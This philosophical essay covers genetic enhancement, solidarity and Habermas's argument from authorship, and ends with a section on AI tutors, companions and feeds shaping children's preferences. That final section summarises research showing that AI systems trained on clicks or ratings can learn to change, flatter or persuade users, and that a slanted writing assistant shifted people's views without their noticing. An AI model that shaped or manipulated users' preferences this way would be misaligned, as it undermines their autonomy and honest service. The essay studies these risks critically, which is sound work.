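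Luck is harder to see in the natural lottery than in a card game, because talent affects how hard people work. A musical child practises more, partly because practising goes well. Peter Andre studied a simple version of this in *Shallow Meritocracy*, published in 2025. He randomly assigned workers a high or low rate of pay, and those on the low rate tended to work less. American participants then decided how much the workers deserved. They rewarded effort the same way at either rate, making no allowance for the bad luck that had discouraged some workers. Some participants thought this was fair. Others saw that luck had shaped the effort, but made no correction because they didn't know how hard the unlucky workers would have worked at the high rate.

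This weakens Sandel's prediction that enhancement would erode solidarity. If people already treat the results of natural talent as earned, the solidarity that supposedly rests on the natural lottery may be fairly weak, and enhancement can't destroy much of it. His moral argument could still be sound, but most people would not yet have accepted it.

None of these experiments involved enhancement. Researchers could repeat the first with workers whose advantage came from nature, from something their parents had bought, or from something they had bought themselves. *Sandel against enhancement*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, suggests studying enhancements we already have, such as whether parents who get braces for their children become less sympathetic to people with crooked teeth, or whether societies grew harsher toward the poor after mass vaccination or universal schooling. The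 notes' guess is that the effect on individuals would be small, and that the comparison between societies would be hard to interpret because countries introduced vaccines and welfare states at about the same time. That is a reasonable guess, and the history at least shows that people can gain a great deal of control over their fate while building the institutions Sandel wants to protect.

### Gratitude and its substitutes

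Hauskeller uses gratitude to give Sandel's claim a more definite mechanism. He thinks that giving out of gratitude, as blood donors do, creates a social bond that buying and selling doesn't. He also thinks that people who believe they control everything will stop giving in this way.

Danaher, in *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility*, doubts that people need a sense of giftedness to feel grateful, or need to feel grateful to help one another. A collector may be very grateful to the dealer who sells him a rare book, even though he paid full price. Empathy and trust can also move people to help, whether or not they feel grateful. If so, a society could lose some of its sense of giftedness and still have plenty of blood donors. He also thinks we shouldn't be too fussy about motives, since if paying donors brought in more blood, patients would have good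 reason to prefer payment.

His most ambitious reply is that we could enhance solidarity itself. People can already become more grateful by keeping a gratitude diary, and some early, disputed evidence suggests that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin increases trust. *Normal Human Variation* adds that our present levels of solidarity result partly from arbitrary biological and social factors, so we have no reason to treat them as ideal. Marginal Revolution predicts that parents would choose caring children, because caring people attract better partners and do better in job interviews, and may also be more obedient.

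The diary is plausible and harmless. The prediction about parents is much less certain, since a mother may want other people's children to be very generous but her own to be only moderately so. Kurtulmuş notes a related danger, that a few selfish people could take advantage of a population that had become very altruistic. The remedy is also odd, because parents would be designing their daughter to feel that not everything should be designed. But this doesn't show that it would fail, and if she did turn out kind, the people she helped would have little reason to object.

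Danaher admits that these replies leave one worry unanswered. People might come to see every failing as something the person could have fixed, and more empathy may not help if they think sufferers have only themselves to blame. Danaher hopes that a fair distribution of responsibility could prevent this.

### The tyranny of merit

Sandel now thinks that solidarity has largely eroded without any help from genetics. In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), he argues that decades of telling people they can rise as far as their talents take them have made the winners arrogant and humiliated everyone else. A perfectly fair competition would make this worse, since the losers couldn't blame unfairness. He still invokes the natural lottery, because even the winner of a fair race didn't earn her natural gifts. But he also criticizes luck egalitarians for helping only people whose troubles aren't their own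 fault, which requires officials to sort the unlucky from the irresponsible and marks those they help as inferior.

This improves on the earlier argument but also undermines it. In 2004 Sandel had written that we owe help to those who lack gifts "through no fault of their own". If solidarity shouldn't depend on sorting people by fault, it also shouldn't depend so heavily on the line between chance and choice, and it matters less if enhancement moves that line. The later book relies more on the idea that citizens depend on one another's work. At the Berggruen ceremony in April 2026, the Harvard Gazette reports, he recommended telling young people to work hard at developing their talents and to acknowledge their luck. He also said that many working people feel that graduates look down on them and their work. A surgeon, for example, can respect the hospital's cleaners without first working out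 how much of her career was luck.

Sandel has begun to say similar things about artificial intelligence. El País' *Michael J. Sandel reclama a la izquierda poner en el centro* reports that at a festival in Madrid in May 2026, he recalled how politicians had defended globalization. They said that the winners' gains would compensate the losers, which never happened, and then implied that those who hadn't succeeded had themselves to blame. He sees the same pattern in the claim that AI will inevitably replace human work, which he calls a false necessity promoted by technology oligarchs. He thinks citizens should decide democratically how to use the technology.

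AI might strengthen Sandel's older argument for solidarity, which is based on luck. If machines did most of the work, their owners could hardly say that they had earned the proceeds by their own talent and effort, so the moral case for sharing would be stronger than it is for a surgeon's salary. But Molina, Bucca and Macy's card players suggest that the owners may not see it that way. People who bought the right shares early can usually credit their own judgment. And if people no longer depended on one another's work, Sandel would lose the reason for solidarity on which he has lately come to rely.

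## Habermas's argument from authorship of one's own life

Sandel's arguments are about what parents, neighbours and taxpayers would lose. Habermas thinks the designed child may also have a complaint of her own. Suppose Nora is nineteen and plays the cello well, but is thinking of giving it up to become a vet. Her mother then tells her that a clinic edited the embryo she grew from to give her a musical ear. (No clinic can yet do this.) Nora is healthy, her parents are kind, and they never made her practise more than her friends did, so if anyone has wronged her, it isn't obvious how.

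Habermas himself discusses musical talent. He concedes that if Nora adopts her parents' hopes and sees her talent as an opportunity, she is much like a girl from a family of doctors who is glad to study medicine. He worries about what he calls dissonant cases, in which she wants something else, and nobody can rule these out beforehand.

Habermas makes two separate claims about such a person. The first is that Nora may be unable to see herself as the "undivided author" of her life. The second is that she and her designers cannot relate as equals, because she can neither respond to their design nor reverse it. The second claim would still apply if Nora loved the cello and never doubted that her life was her own.

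### The grown and the made

A carpenter decides what a piece of timber will become. A farmer, doctor or animal breeder works on something that is already growing by itself, and fails if she ignores how it grows. Habermas adapts this contrast from Aristotle and thinks people still rely on it every day, even though industrial farming and high-tech medicine have strained it. Parents who edit an embryo to suit their tastes treat a human being more like the timber. They consult only their own preferences, but the embryo becomes a person who has to live with their choice.

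Nora might then come to see her own ear as a product. Habermas borrows the philosopher Helmuth Plessner's idea that a person both is a body and has one. While Nora is absorbed in a piece of music, her hands and ears are part of her. When she gets a cramp and stops to examine her hand, it becomes something she has. Habermas suspects that learning about the edit could push her toward seeing her body as something she has. But he also doubts it, because people got over Copernicus and Darwin, and they might get used to this too and say "so what?"

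Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, a review of Habermas's book, objects that many biologists would find the line between grown and made less clear than he does. They can see a human genome as the record of one successful run of self-replication, and it is hard to see why that would make it special. This would be a serious problem if Habermas thought natural genomes were sacred, but he objects because somebody else made a permanent choice that Nora could not refuse. He says his criticism would lapse if she had chosen the edit herself as an adult or could painlessly undo it. The edit would be just as artificial in those cases.

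### Birth as a new beginning

Habermas still has to explain why a person's freedom should depend on how she began. He starts from the Danish philosopher Kierkegaard, for whom being oneself means looking back on a life one mostly didn't choose, taking responsibility for it and deciding how to go on. Kierkegaard says that such a person is "his own editor". To edit her life, Nora needs some distance from it. But her parents and teachers helped form the person who does the editing. If she were only the product of their influence, she couldn't judge it independently.

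Habermas answers that she is also a body, with a natural constitution that predates her upbringing. He connects this with what the political theorist Hannah Arendt called natality. Arendt thought that every birth brings somebody new into the world, and that people can begin new things by acting because they are newcomers themselves. Habermas adds that this beginning must be outside other people's control, a condition that both nature and God meet. He therefore needs less than what Kahane calls the absolutely unbidden. A believer who thinks God chose her talents still has the right sort of beginning, because no other human being chose them.

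Habermas admits that this conclusion doesn't follow from Arendt's account, and says in the postscript that the link between an uncontrolled beginning and freedom needs deeper analysis. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, points out that other people already influence us before birth, through our mother's diet or by playing music to us in the womb, and nobody thinks this stops us from leading our own lives. Pugh suggests that people define who they are by examining their values, which doesn't require a part of the self that came first.

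That seems right. If Nora wants some distance from her upbringing, she can move to another city, make friends who have never heard of Elgar and find out what she enjoys, all without thinking about her genome. Even if she did need a past that nobody had planned, an edit that improved her musical ear would leave most of her genome to chance.

### Sharing the authorship

The first claim can hold without natality. When Nora compares the cello with veterinary school, she may feel that her parents have already had a say. In Habermas's terms, the designer has become a co-author of her life. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy objected that the origin of a person's genes doesn't affect her moral standing, and Dieter Birnbacher pointed to test-tube babies, who have grown up without anyone doubting that they are equals. Habermas agrees that other people would probably accept Nora and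 that her parents haven't violated her rights, but he fears a different harm, that she will think less of herself.

Sandel objects that no child picks her own traits, and this applies to Nora's ear too. A reviewer for New Humanist takes Habermas to mean that enhanced people can't live autonomously because they didn't choose their enhanced nature. On that reading, nobody could live autonomously, since nobody chooses their nature.

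But he argues that somebody else did choose. If you're driving to see a friend and find a fallen tree across the road, you take the long way round and think no more about it. If your neighbour put the tree there because he thinks you see too much of this friend, the detour is the same length, but he is trying to run your life. In the same way, Habermas says, Nora can't regard her designer's intention as just another circumstance that limits her.

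This only partly answers Sandel. Habermas writes of people tied to the "irreversible intentions" of others, but parents can give up their intentions even though the edit is permanent. Nora's mother can tell her that she once hoped for a musician but will be just as happy with a vet. Only Nora's edited ear for music would then remain. Kind parents may well leave an edited daughter freer than ambitious parents leave an unedited one. Sandel thinks Habermas is right to connect freedom with a beginning we don't control, but he thinks the connection makes more sense as part of the case for giftedness than as an argument about autonomy.

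Another objection to Habermas's talk of genetic programming is that genes are not a programme. Their effects depend on one another and on the environment, and a good ear does little for a girl who never hears music. *An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas' Argument from Human Nature* takes him to hold that enhancement alters "the very essence that makes the child who he is". But Habermas says that changing a single trait leaves a person's identity intact, which is why she can later look back and object. He also denies that his argument assumes genetic determinism. Nora is troubled by what her parents were trying to do, whether or not it worked.

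This reply makes the harm depend on how Nora reacts. She would have less reason to see her playing as part of her parents' genetic plan if she learned that it came mostly from ten years of lessons and very little from the edit. Pugh calls this part of the case the empirical argument, because it says that designed children might feel unfree. Researchers cannot check this by asking adults with edited talents, because there are none.

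Nora could also feel less free without being less free. If she wrongly believes that she has to play, somebody should tell her that she doesn't. The preprint of *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* replies on Habermas's behalf that telling her would not be enough, because ordinary teenagers can rebel against their parents, but Nora carries the thing she wants to rebel against in her own body. Her belief may also keep her from choosing not to play. But she still has that choice, and the best remedy is to persuade her that she does. Her parents have a reason to hesitate if she might feel trapped, but that doesn't show that the edit itself took away any of her freedom.

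If the harm comes from knowing, Nora's parents might try to avoid it by never telling her. Habermas replies that they would then deceive her about an important fact of her life. They would, but deception is a different wrong, one that parents also commit when they hide an adoption.

### Whether designer and designed can be equals

Children depend on their parents, but the dependence normally fades, and a daughter may end up managing her mother's bank account. She will always owe her parents her existence, but Habermas says this debt concerns only the fact that she exists, not what she is like. If her mother designs her, her mother also decides some of what she is like, and the two can never change places because the daughter can't design her mother. Habermas thinks modern law and morality assume that no person's dependence on another has to be permanent. Our societies are full of oppression,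 but it shocks us because we know things could be different.

He doesn't think a democratic vote could restore the balance. If citizens required parents to have musical children, they would impose one idea of a good life on everybody. If they only permitted the edit, Nora's parents would still be responsible for choosing it.

Habermas's argument faces a difficulty because parents constantly make irreversible choices for their children that the children can't make for them in return. A couple who emigrate from Poland to Canada decide that their baby will have a Canadian childhood. She can never have a Polish one, and she can't decide where her parents grow up. Yet nobody thinks that at thirty she is less than their equal. Habermas could reply that she can at least talk to her parents about their choice, but Nora can talk to hers too, and the edit hasn't affected her ability to argue.

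Habermas imagines parents choosing docility, among other traits. A daughter made docile might never object to anything her parents did, and her silence would not show that she was content. His claim about equality is much stronger here than in Nora's case, because the parents would have weakened their daughter's ability to stand up to them.

The inequality might also be less permanent than Habermas assumes. Pugh cites Nick Bostrom's reply that our descendants will presumably have better technology than we do, and so could undo our designs. Pugh doesn't think this removes the problem. Nora would probably have to wait until she was old enough to consent, and her parents might refuse to consent for her before then. She might not tell them she was unhappy if they had spent a lot of money on her. Pugh compares such a child with people who have gender dysphoria and with circumcised men who feel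 alienated from their bodies. Their distress shows how bad it can be to feel at odds with one's body, though a musical ear seems easier to live with, since Nora can choose not to play the cello.

### What a child would have agreed to

Habermas allows some edits. His test is whether we can reasonably presume that the future person would consent. A doctor who repairs a gene for a fatal childhood disease can treat the embryo as a patient who will one day be able to say yes or no. Habermas thinks we can presume consent only when the aim is to prevent extreme suffering that practically everyone would reject, whatever else they valued. Being unmusical isn't in that category. Even if Nora is delighted with her musical ear, that doesn't justify the edit, because the test concerns what her parents were entitled to assume before she could tell them.

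The test lets Habermas separate therapy from enhancement without defining a normal human body. He accepts that the boundary will need continual interpretation and that citizens would have to argue about each new disease.

Pugh sees a tension between this test and the argument from natality. Presumed consent may explain why removing a child's disease is fair, but it doesn't give her an uncontrolled beginning. If freedom requires a genome that nobody has planned, a child whose parents removed a disease fails that requirement as much as Nora does. Habermas could reply that a cure, unlike a musical ear, doesn't come with a plan for the child's life. Pugh answers that health is also a value and that people disagree about what it includes. Some deaf parents, for example, don't consider deafness an affliction.

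That disagreement hardly matters for a disease that kills in infancy. Habermas should probably accept the tension and give up the strict claim about natality. He can still object to parents who design their child to follow a particular plan.

If the problem is parents imposing their plans on a child, though, Habermas has less reason to oppose enhancing traits that are useful in nearly any plan. Buchanan, Brock and colleagues call these traits general-purpose means and give the example of a good memory, which would help a cellist or a vet. Improving a child's memory seems to widen her choices. Habermas answers that parents can't know that it will. He says that being unable to forget can be a curse, that high intelligence may provoke envy, and that even a mild physical handicap could turn out to be an advantage.

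Pugh replies that parents never have that kind of certainty. They read bedtime stories because these will probably help a child to read, though they can't rule out that the stories will make her deeply melancholy. This is a good reply, and Habermas himself accepts that choosing more general traits carries less danger of prescribing an identity. Pugh does allow that if the alienation in a dissonant case were terrible enough, even a very small risk of it might count against the edit. But it's hard to see why a good memory would alienate anyone, since having one doesn't commit a person to using it in any particular way. The argument is therefore stronger against Nora's ear than against a better memory, which more parents would probably want.

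### Early training and the open future

The comparison with tutoring is a problem for this argument too, since a small child consents to neither lessons nor genetic edits. Habermas answers that parents bring up a child largely by talking to her. They have reasons for what they do, even if she is too young to assess them, and when she is older she can challenge those reasons and free herself from the effects of her upbringing. He thinks even a neurosis may be resolved through psychoanalysis. By contrast, he calls the genetic programme a "mute" fact that she can't answer.

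In his postscript, Habermas considers the harder case of a future soloist, who may have to start training before she can accept or refuse it. Suppose Nora's friend Tom has practised the violin for hours every day since he was four because his father insisted. Tom wants to be a vet too, and he regrets spending his childhood indoors. Habermas answers that if such training really is as irreversible and specific as a genetic edit, the same criticism applies to both, so parents can't use one to excuse the other. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* says that he "bites the bullet" here. Sandel gave much the same answer about intensive tutoring.

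The answer is consistent, but it moves the dividing line to whether a person can later shake off an influence. Genes and upbringing both include some influences that people can shake off and some that they can't. Nora can neglect her ear more easily than Tom can get his childhood back. She can also contest the edit much as Habermas describes, because her mother is there to explain herself, apologize or say that she would do it differently now. Contesting it won't make Nora's ear ordinary, but people who inherited a good ear can't change theirs by objecting either.

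The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a different account of what parents owe their children in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A small child can't yet exercise some of her rights, such as the right to choose her occupation or religion, so Feinberg thought adults must protect them until she can. Parents violate these rights when they close off important options too early. One of his main examples was the Amish parents who went to court in the United States to take their children out of school after eighth grade.

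Feinberg would ask what Nora can still become. The edit gave her an option and took none away, so on his account she has little to complain about. Tom may have a complaint if all that practice left him without the grades to study anything else. Habermas would still criticize Nora's parents, because he also cares whose plan it was. Conversely, if Nora's parents had secretly made her tone-deaf and she never found out, Feinberg could say that they had wronged her, although she would feel no less the author of her life. His test is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on how anybody feels. But no future can be completely open, since an afternoon spent on the cello can't be spent swimming, so his test still requires a judgement about which options matter.

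### If her parents had selected her

Now suppose that the clinic had tested five embryos without editing any, and Nora's parents had picked the one with the best score for musical ability. The non-identity problem makes this case awkward for Habermas. His designed person wishes that her parents had left her alone, but without the selection Nora would probably not exist.

Ronald Dworkin raised a related difficulty with Habermas, who discusses it using the example of choosing a child's sex. Habermas thinks a girl can't seriously object that she would rather have been a boy, because the boy would have been another person. He replies that other people may still criticize a design so thorough that the person it produces can't object to it. That is fair, but they would need a reason other than that person's own wish to have been left alone.

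Habermas's main objection to selection is instead that parents create embryos on the condition that they pass a test. The parents can't presume the consent of an embryo they reject, since it never becomes a person who could confirm it. He is unsure whether even a grave disease justifies this. But the objection concerns the rejected embryos, so it gives Nora no grounds for complaint. Nobody wrote her genome, which is as much a product of chance as her cousin's.

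She might still be hurt to learn that she exists because her parents wanted a child with a musical ear, particularly if she has just sold her cello. That hurt is closer to Gheaus's worry about conditional love than to the loss of authorship. Clinics can already select embryos, but editing one for musical talent remains imaginary, so the argument from authorship applies less to what parents can do now than to what Habermas thought they might do later.

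### An ethics of the species

Habermas doesn't claim to have proved that designing children is morally wrong. He distinguishes moral questions, about what is fair to everyone, from ethical questions, about how to live and who we want to be. He thinks people can in principle agree on moral questions by exchanging reasons, but he had long held that philosophers should leave ethical questions to individuals and communities.

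Habermas makes an exception for genetic design. He thinks all human beings share one ethical question, which is how they understand themselves as a species. People can hold one another responsible, and treat one another as equals, only while they see themselves as authors of their own lives. If design undermined that view, it would undermine morality as a whole, and a moral argument against design would assume the self-understanding that design threatens. So his argument, which he calls a species ethics, appeals instead to a preference for a life with morality. He expects most of us to share it, since he thinks a life without morality would not be worth living.

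*Ruptured formalism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy* on Habermas's book, argues that he has been forced to give up his strict separation of moral from ethical questions. Habermas more or less says so when he asks at the outset whether philosophy can stay out of this particular ethical question. But he also wanted reasons that citizens of any faith or none could accept, and he admits that people will go on disagreeing about what it is to be human. He can claim only that some of these views fit better with equal respect than others.

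Habermas also seems to exaggerate how fragile morality is. The belief in human equality spread in societies where some people owned others, and many of those who asserted it most firmly were slaves. It's hard to believe it couldn't survive a few parents editing their children's ears. Habermas might reply that a slave could at least imagine changing places with his master. But Nora can know just as well that choosing her ear gave her mother no authority over her.

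In *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?*, Hockings (2024) thinks the argument from autonomy holds promise if it concentrates on how a society helps children become individuals and how that might change in the future. He also thinks Habermas was wrong to rely on autonomy alone, and he recommends a precautionary approach for society as a whole.

This is more plausible than the original argument because it doesn't depend on how one young woman reacts. If Nora were the only edited child in her class, she would probably be fine, since her teachers and friends would go on treating her plans as her own. But if most of her classmates had edited talents too, the school might choose their lessons to match, and their parents might treat a change of plan as a defect in a product. A girl who wanted to be a vet might then have to explain why she wasn't using her musical talent.

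## Authorship when AI shapes upbringing and preferences

Software already helps shape the upbringing of many children, though no clinic can yet edit a child for music. Nora's cousin Iris is thirteen. She learns algebra from an AI tutor that her school bought, and most evenings she chats with an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend. She also watches a feed of videos chosen by a program that predicts what she will watch. Nobody has edited her genome, but at nineteen she may want quite different things from what she would have wanted without this software. She could then ask whether her life has a co-author too.

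### How many children use it

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*. They found that 64% used chatbots, 54% had used them for schoolwork, and 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that 26% said in 2024 that they used ChatGPT for schoolwork, though that question covered only ChatGPT.

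Companion use is harder to measure. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Yet only 16% of teenagers in Pew's survey had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media counted ChatGPT if a teenager used it as a companion, and its researcher Michael Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. The 72% is therefore probably too high. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 80% of companion users in the Common Sense Media survey spent more time with real friends than with companions, and half didn't trust what companions told them.

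Younger children also use AI. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. More than four in ten said that no parent had ever talked with them about AI safety. In Pew's survey, about half of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. This is a problem for Habermas, who relies on parents being there to explain themselves, because some of these parents don't know about the chatbot use they would need to explain.

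### Habermas's tests

Habermas tolerates ordinary upbringing because a child can later dispute it and free herself from it, which he thinks she can't do with a genetic design. His reasons suggest four questions about any influence on Iris: whether somebody else intends the result, whether she can see the influence, whether she can dispute it, and whether she can undo it.

The tutor's purpose is clear, since the school wants Iris to learn algebra, but the feed's purpose is less clear. Suppose the feed gradually turns her into a devoted follower of celebrity gossip. The company wanted the program to keep people watching, but nobody there decided that Iris should care about gossip. In the earlier example, a neighbour blocked the road because he disapproved of your friend. The company is more like a neighbour who has a machine drop trees wherever they will send drivers past his shop. He has never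 heard of your friend, but you can still ask him to explain himself. In his foreword, Habermas worried that genetic design would produce a web of actions "for which no one can be called to account". That description fits feeds fairly well, unless we hold companies responsible for the goals they set.

In slides for the 2025 survey *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb tells parents that children use recommendation feeds every day, "often without realizing it", and that such programs are hard to question because they work out of sight. A companion is easier to notice, because Iris knows that she is talking to a program, but knowing this may not protect her. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) retells the story of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum,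 had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

Iris can answer back to a chatbot by typing whatever she likes. If she asks the tutor why she needs algebra, it will reply patiently, but it didn't choose algebra, and winning an argument with it won't change the school's decision. With a companion, she may win too easily. If Iris tells her father that she is leaving the swimming team, he will probably object, and in arguing with him she may discover how much the decision matters to her. A companion that calls the decision brave doesn't give her that argument. She can reply to the feed only by scrolling past.

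She can undo most of this by deleting the app, which is easier than reversing a genetic edit. But she won't get back the evenings she spent on it or lose the tastes she picked up, and if she has come to love gossip, she won't want to delete it.

| Influence | Does somebody intend the result? | Can she see it? | Can she answer back? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher | Yes, openly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
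| AI tutor | Yes, the school or the company | Mostly | To the program, but not to whoever set its goal | Mostly |
| AI companion | The company may intend that she keeps talking | She knows it is a program, but not what its makers want from it | Yes, but it may simply agree | She can delete it, though she may miss it |
| Feed | Somebody intends that she keeps watching, but nobody intends the particular taste | Often not | Hardly | She can stop watching, but the taste may stay |
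| Genetic edit | Yes, her parents | Only if somebody tells her | To her parents | No |

By these tests, AI influence falls between schooling and genetic design, with tutors closest to schooling and feeds closest to design. But software can go further than an edit in one respect, because it can keep adjusting to the child. Nora's parents made their choice once, and the edit stayed the same when she thought of becoming a vet. A feed changes in response to what Iris does, so if she starts to lose interest, it can show her something else the same afternoon.

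### What it means to give people what they want

The company might answer that it only gives Iris what she wants. This is a clear defence if her wants are fixed, as most methods for training AI systems assume. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops that assumption. It starts from a standard model of decisions, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. It then adds a set of states of mind, written θ, each with its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. An action can now change the person's state of mind as well as her situation, and the same step can score differently under two states of mind. Influencing someone's preferences in this way is called preference shaping.

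Suppose an app fills Iris's free time for two months, and each month it can offer either drawing lessons or celebrity clips. At the start, she values a month of drawing at 6 and a month of clips at 4. Her wants stay the same if the app offers drawing in the first month, but if it offers clips, she values drawing at 1 and clips at 10 from the second month on. What it offers in the second month doesn't change her wants. The company then has at least three ways to add up how well it has served her.

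| Whose wants count? | Drawing in both months | Clips in both months | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 10 = 14 | Clips |
| Those she started with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Drawing |
| Those she ends up with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Clips |

Offering one month of each is never the best plan. Every row is a way of giving Iris what she wants, but what she is given depends on the row. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single plan is best from the perspective of every state of mind she could reach.

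They argue that existing systems resemble the rows that favour changing her. A recommendation program trained to maximize clicks over a long period scores each moment by what the user wants at that moment. Companies train chatbots partly on ratings that people give after reading a reply, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. If changing people's wants raises the score, training will tend to produce a program that does it, even if no engineer intends this. The answer to Habermas's question about intention can therefore be "nobody" even where the influence is systematic.

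One remedy is to have the program consider only the current month. It would then offer Iris drawing each time, because 6 is more than 4, and changing her wants helps only if the second month counts. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some influence is rewarded immediately. Misleading headlines, for example, get clicks today but lose the reader's trust later, so a program that looked further ahead would avoid them.

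Another remedy is to count only the wants Iris started with. This seems to suit Habermas, but it would also rule out changes we welcome. If we replace drawing with football videos and clips with chemistry, and keep all the numbers, Iris begins by finding chemistry dull and ends by loving it. A rule that protects her first wants would have kept her from the teacher who changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues observe that retelling a case in this way can reverse our judgement of it while the mathematics stays the same. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

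Their most cautious proposal allows a plan only if, in every state of mind she could reach, Iris would rate it at least as highly as what would have happened without the system. If she would have spent both months drawing anyway, the clips score 8 by her original wants and drawing scores 12, so the app may not offer the clips and may only leave her to her drawing. The chemistry teacher would fail the same test. Carroll and colleagues accept that the proposal is often too restrictive, and note that influencing people can be the whole point of an educational assistant. They compare eight such rules and find a serious flaw in each, even though they assume we know exactly how everyone's wants would change. So better data about Iris wouldn't settle which of her wants should count.

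Kirk and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with companions, because the influence runs both ways. Iris's messages change her companion's replies, which change what she writes next. They use the term socioaffective alignment for how well an AI system behaves within the relationship it and its user create together, which partly shapes the user's preferences. They think people will come to see an AI system as a partner if it remembers them, adapts to them and becomes hard to replace. A boy in the Pew survey looked forward to AI adapting to him, saying, "As it gets to know me, it can fit me better." On Kirk and colleagues' account, he may also change to fit the AI. They admit that the evidence is thin, since much of what researchers know about people and computers comes from single-session experiments.

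### When a preference is one's own

If almost every preference has outside causes, Iris needs a way to tell which preferences are her own. Philosophers proposed several ways to do this before the technology existed.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argues that a desire is fully a person's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her, however she came by it. If an addict takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it, a desire he rejects has moved him, whereas a willing addict is glad to have the craving. Iris's desire to watch gossip until midnight passes Frankfurt's test if she is pleased to be someone who keeps up with celebrities, but fails if she wishes she didn't care about it.

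The difficulty is that the feed may be the reason she is pleased, since videos can teach a girl both what to want and what sort of girl to admire. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which gives a person no direct way to say how she wants her preferences to change.

John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), therefore argued that whether a preference is a person's own depends on how it developed. It is her own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. She must also be able to reflect on it reasonably clearly, without self-deception or anything that impairs her judgement. Suppose the company showed Iris a log of the past two years, listing her lonely evenings and the clips that the program found would keep her watching on them. She might be appalled, or she might laugh and say that she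 would have found those channels anyway. She would probably be touched by a similar record of how her chemistry teacher won her over.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preferences that shrink to fit what is available, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. Like the fox, a lonely boy who finds his AI companion easier than his classmates may conclude that he never cared for parties. We could check by seeing how he responds when somebody invites him to one. Most teenagers don't seem to have adapted in this way, because 67% of the companion users in the 2025 survey still found talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people.

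Christman's account is the most useful of the three for feeds and companions. A program can satisfy Frankfurt's account by shaping Iris's ideals along with her tastes. Elster's explains the boy well, but Iris's habit of watching gossip isn't a response to drawing being out of reach. Christman's test also requires a readable explanation of what the programs did and why, which companies could provide. The test will be hard to apply to a very young child, who can't assess the history of her preferences, but the same difficulty arises when parents teach her bedtime prayers.

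### What researchers have measured

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutoring on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took it away for an exam, those students did 17% worse than classmates who had never had it, because they had relied on the chatbot to solve the practice problems. A fairly simple design change, giving hints instead of answers, improved practice results even more and largely avoided the later harm. But the exam measured only whether students could do the mathematics alone, not whether what they wanted had changed.

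In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the views they reported afterwards, and most of them didn't notice its slant. However, the exposure lasted only minutes, and few people have firm views on the question.

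*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real AI use, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill counts only if she needs it for one of these things, so someone who uses GPS and can't navigate by the stars isn't disempowered by that. By the same reasoning, Iris could forget long division without becoming less the author of her life, but she would become less so if she could no longer work out what she thought of a novel.

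Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user asking the chatbot to judge whether she is a good person. AI models rated the conversations on a four-step scale, and in a check, over 95% of their ratings fell within one step of a human's. Severe potential was rare. The most common severe kind, in which the chatbot might distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Teenagers who go to a chatbot for emotional support presumably talk about relationships much of the time.

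In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that users had already acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the chatbot and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is close to Habermas's fear that a person might not recognize her own actions as hers, although these users quickly noticed the problem. The study found no confirmed case in which a chatbot had distorted someone's value judgements, but its method was very unlikely to find one. It relied on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not regret what they did.

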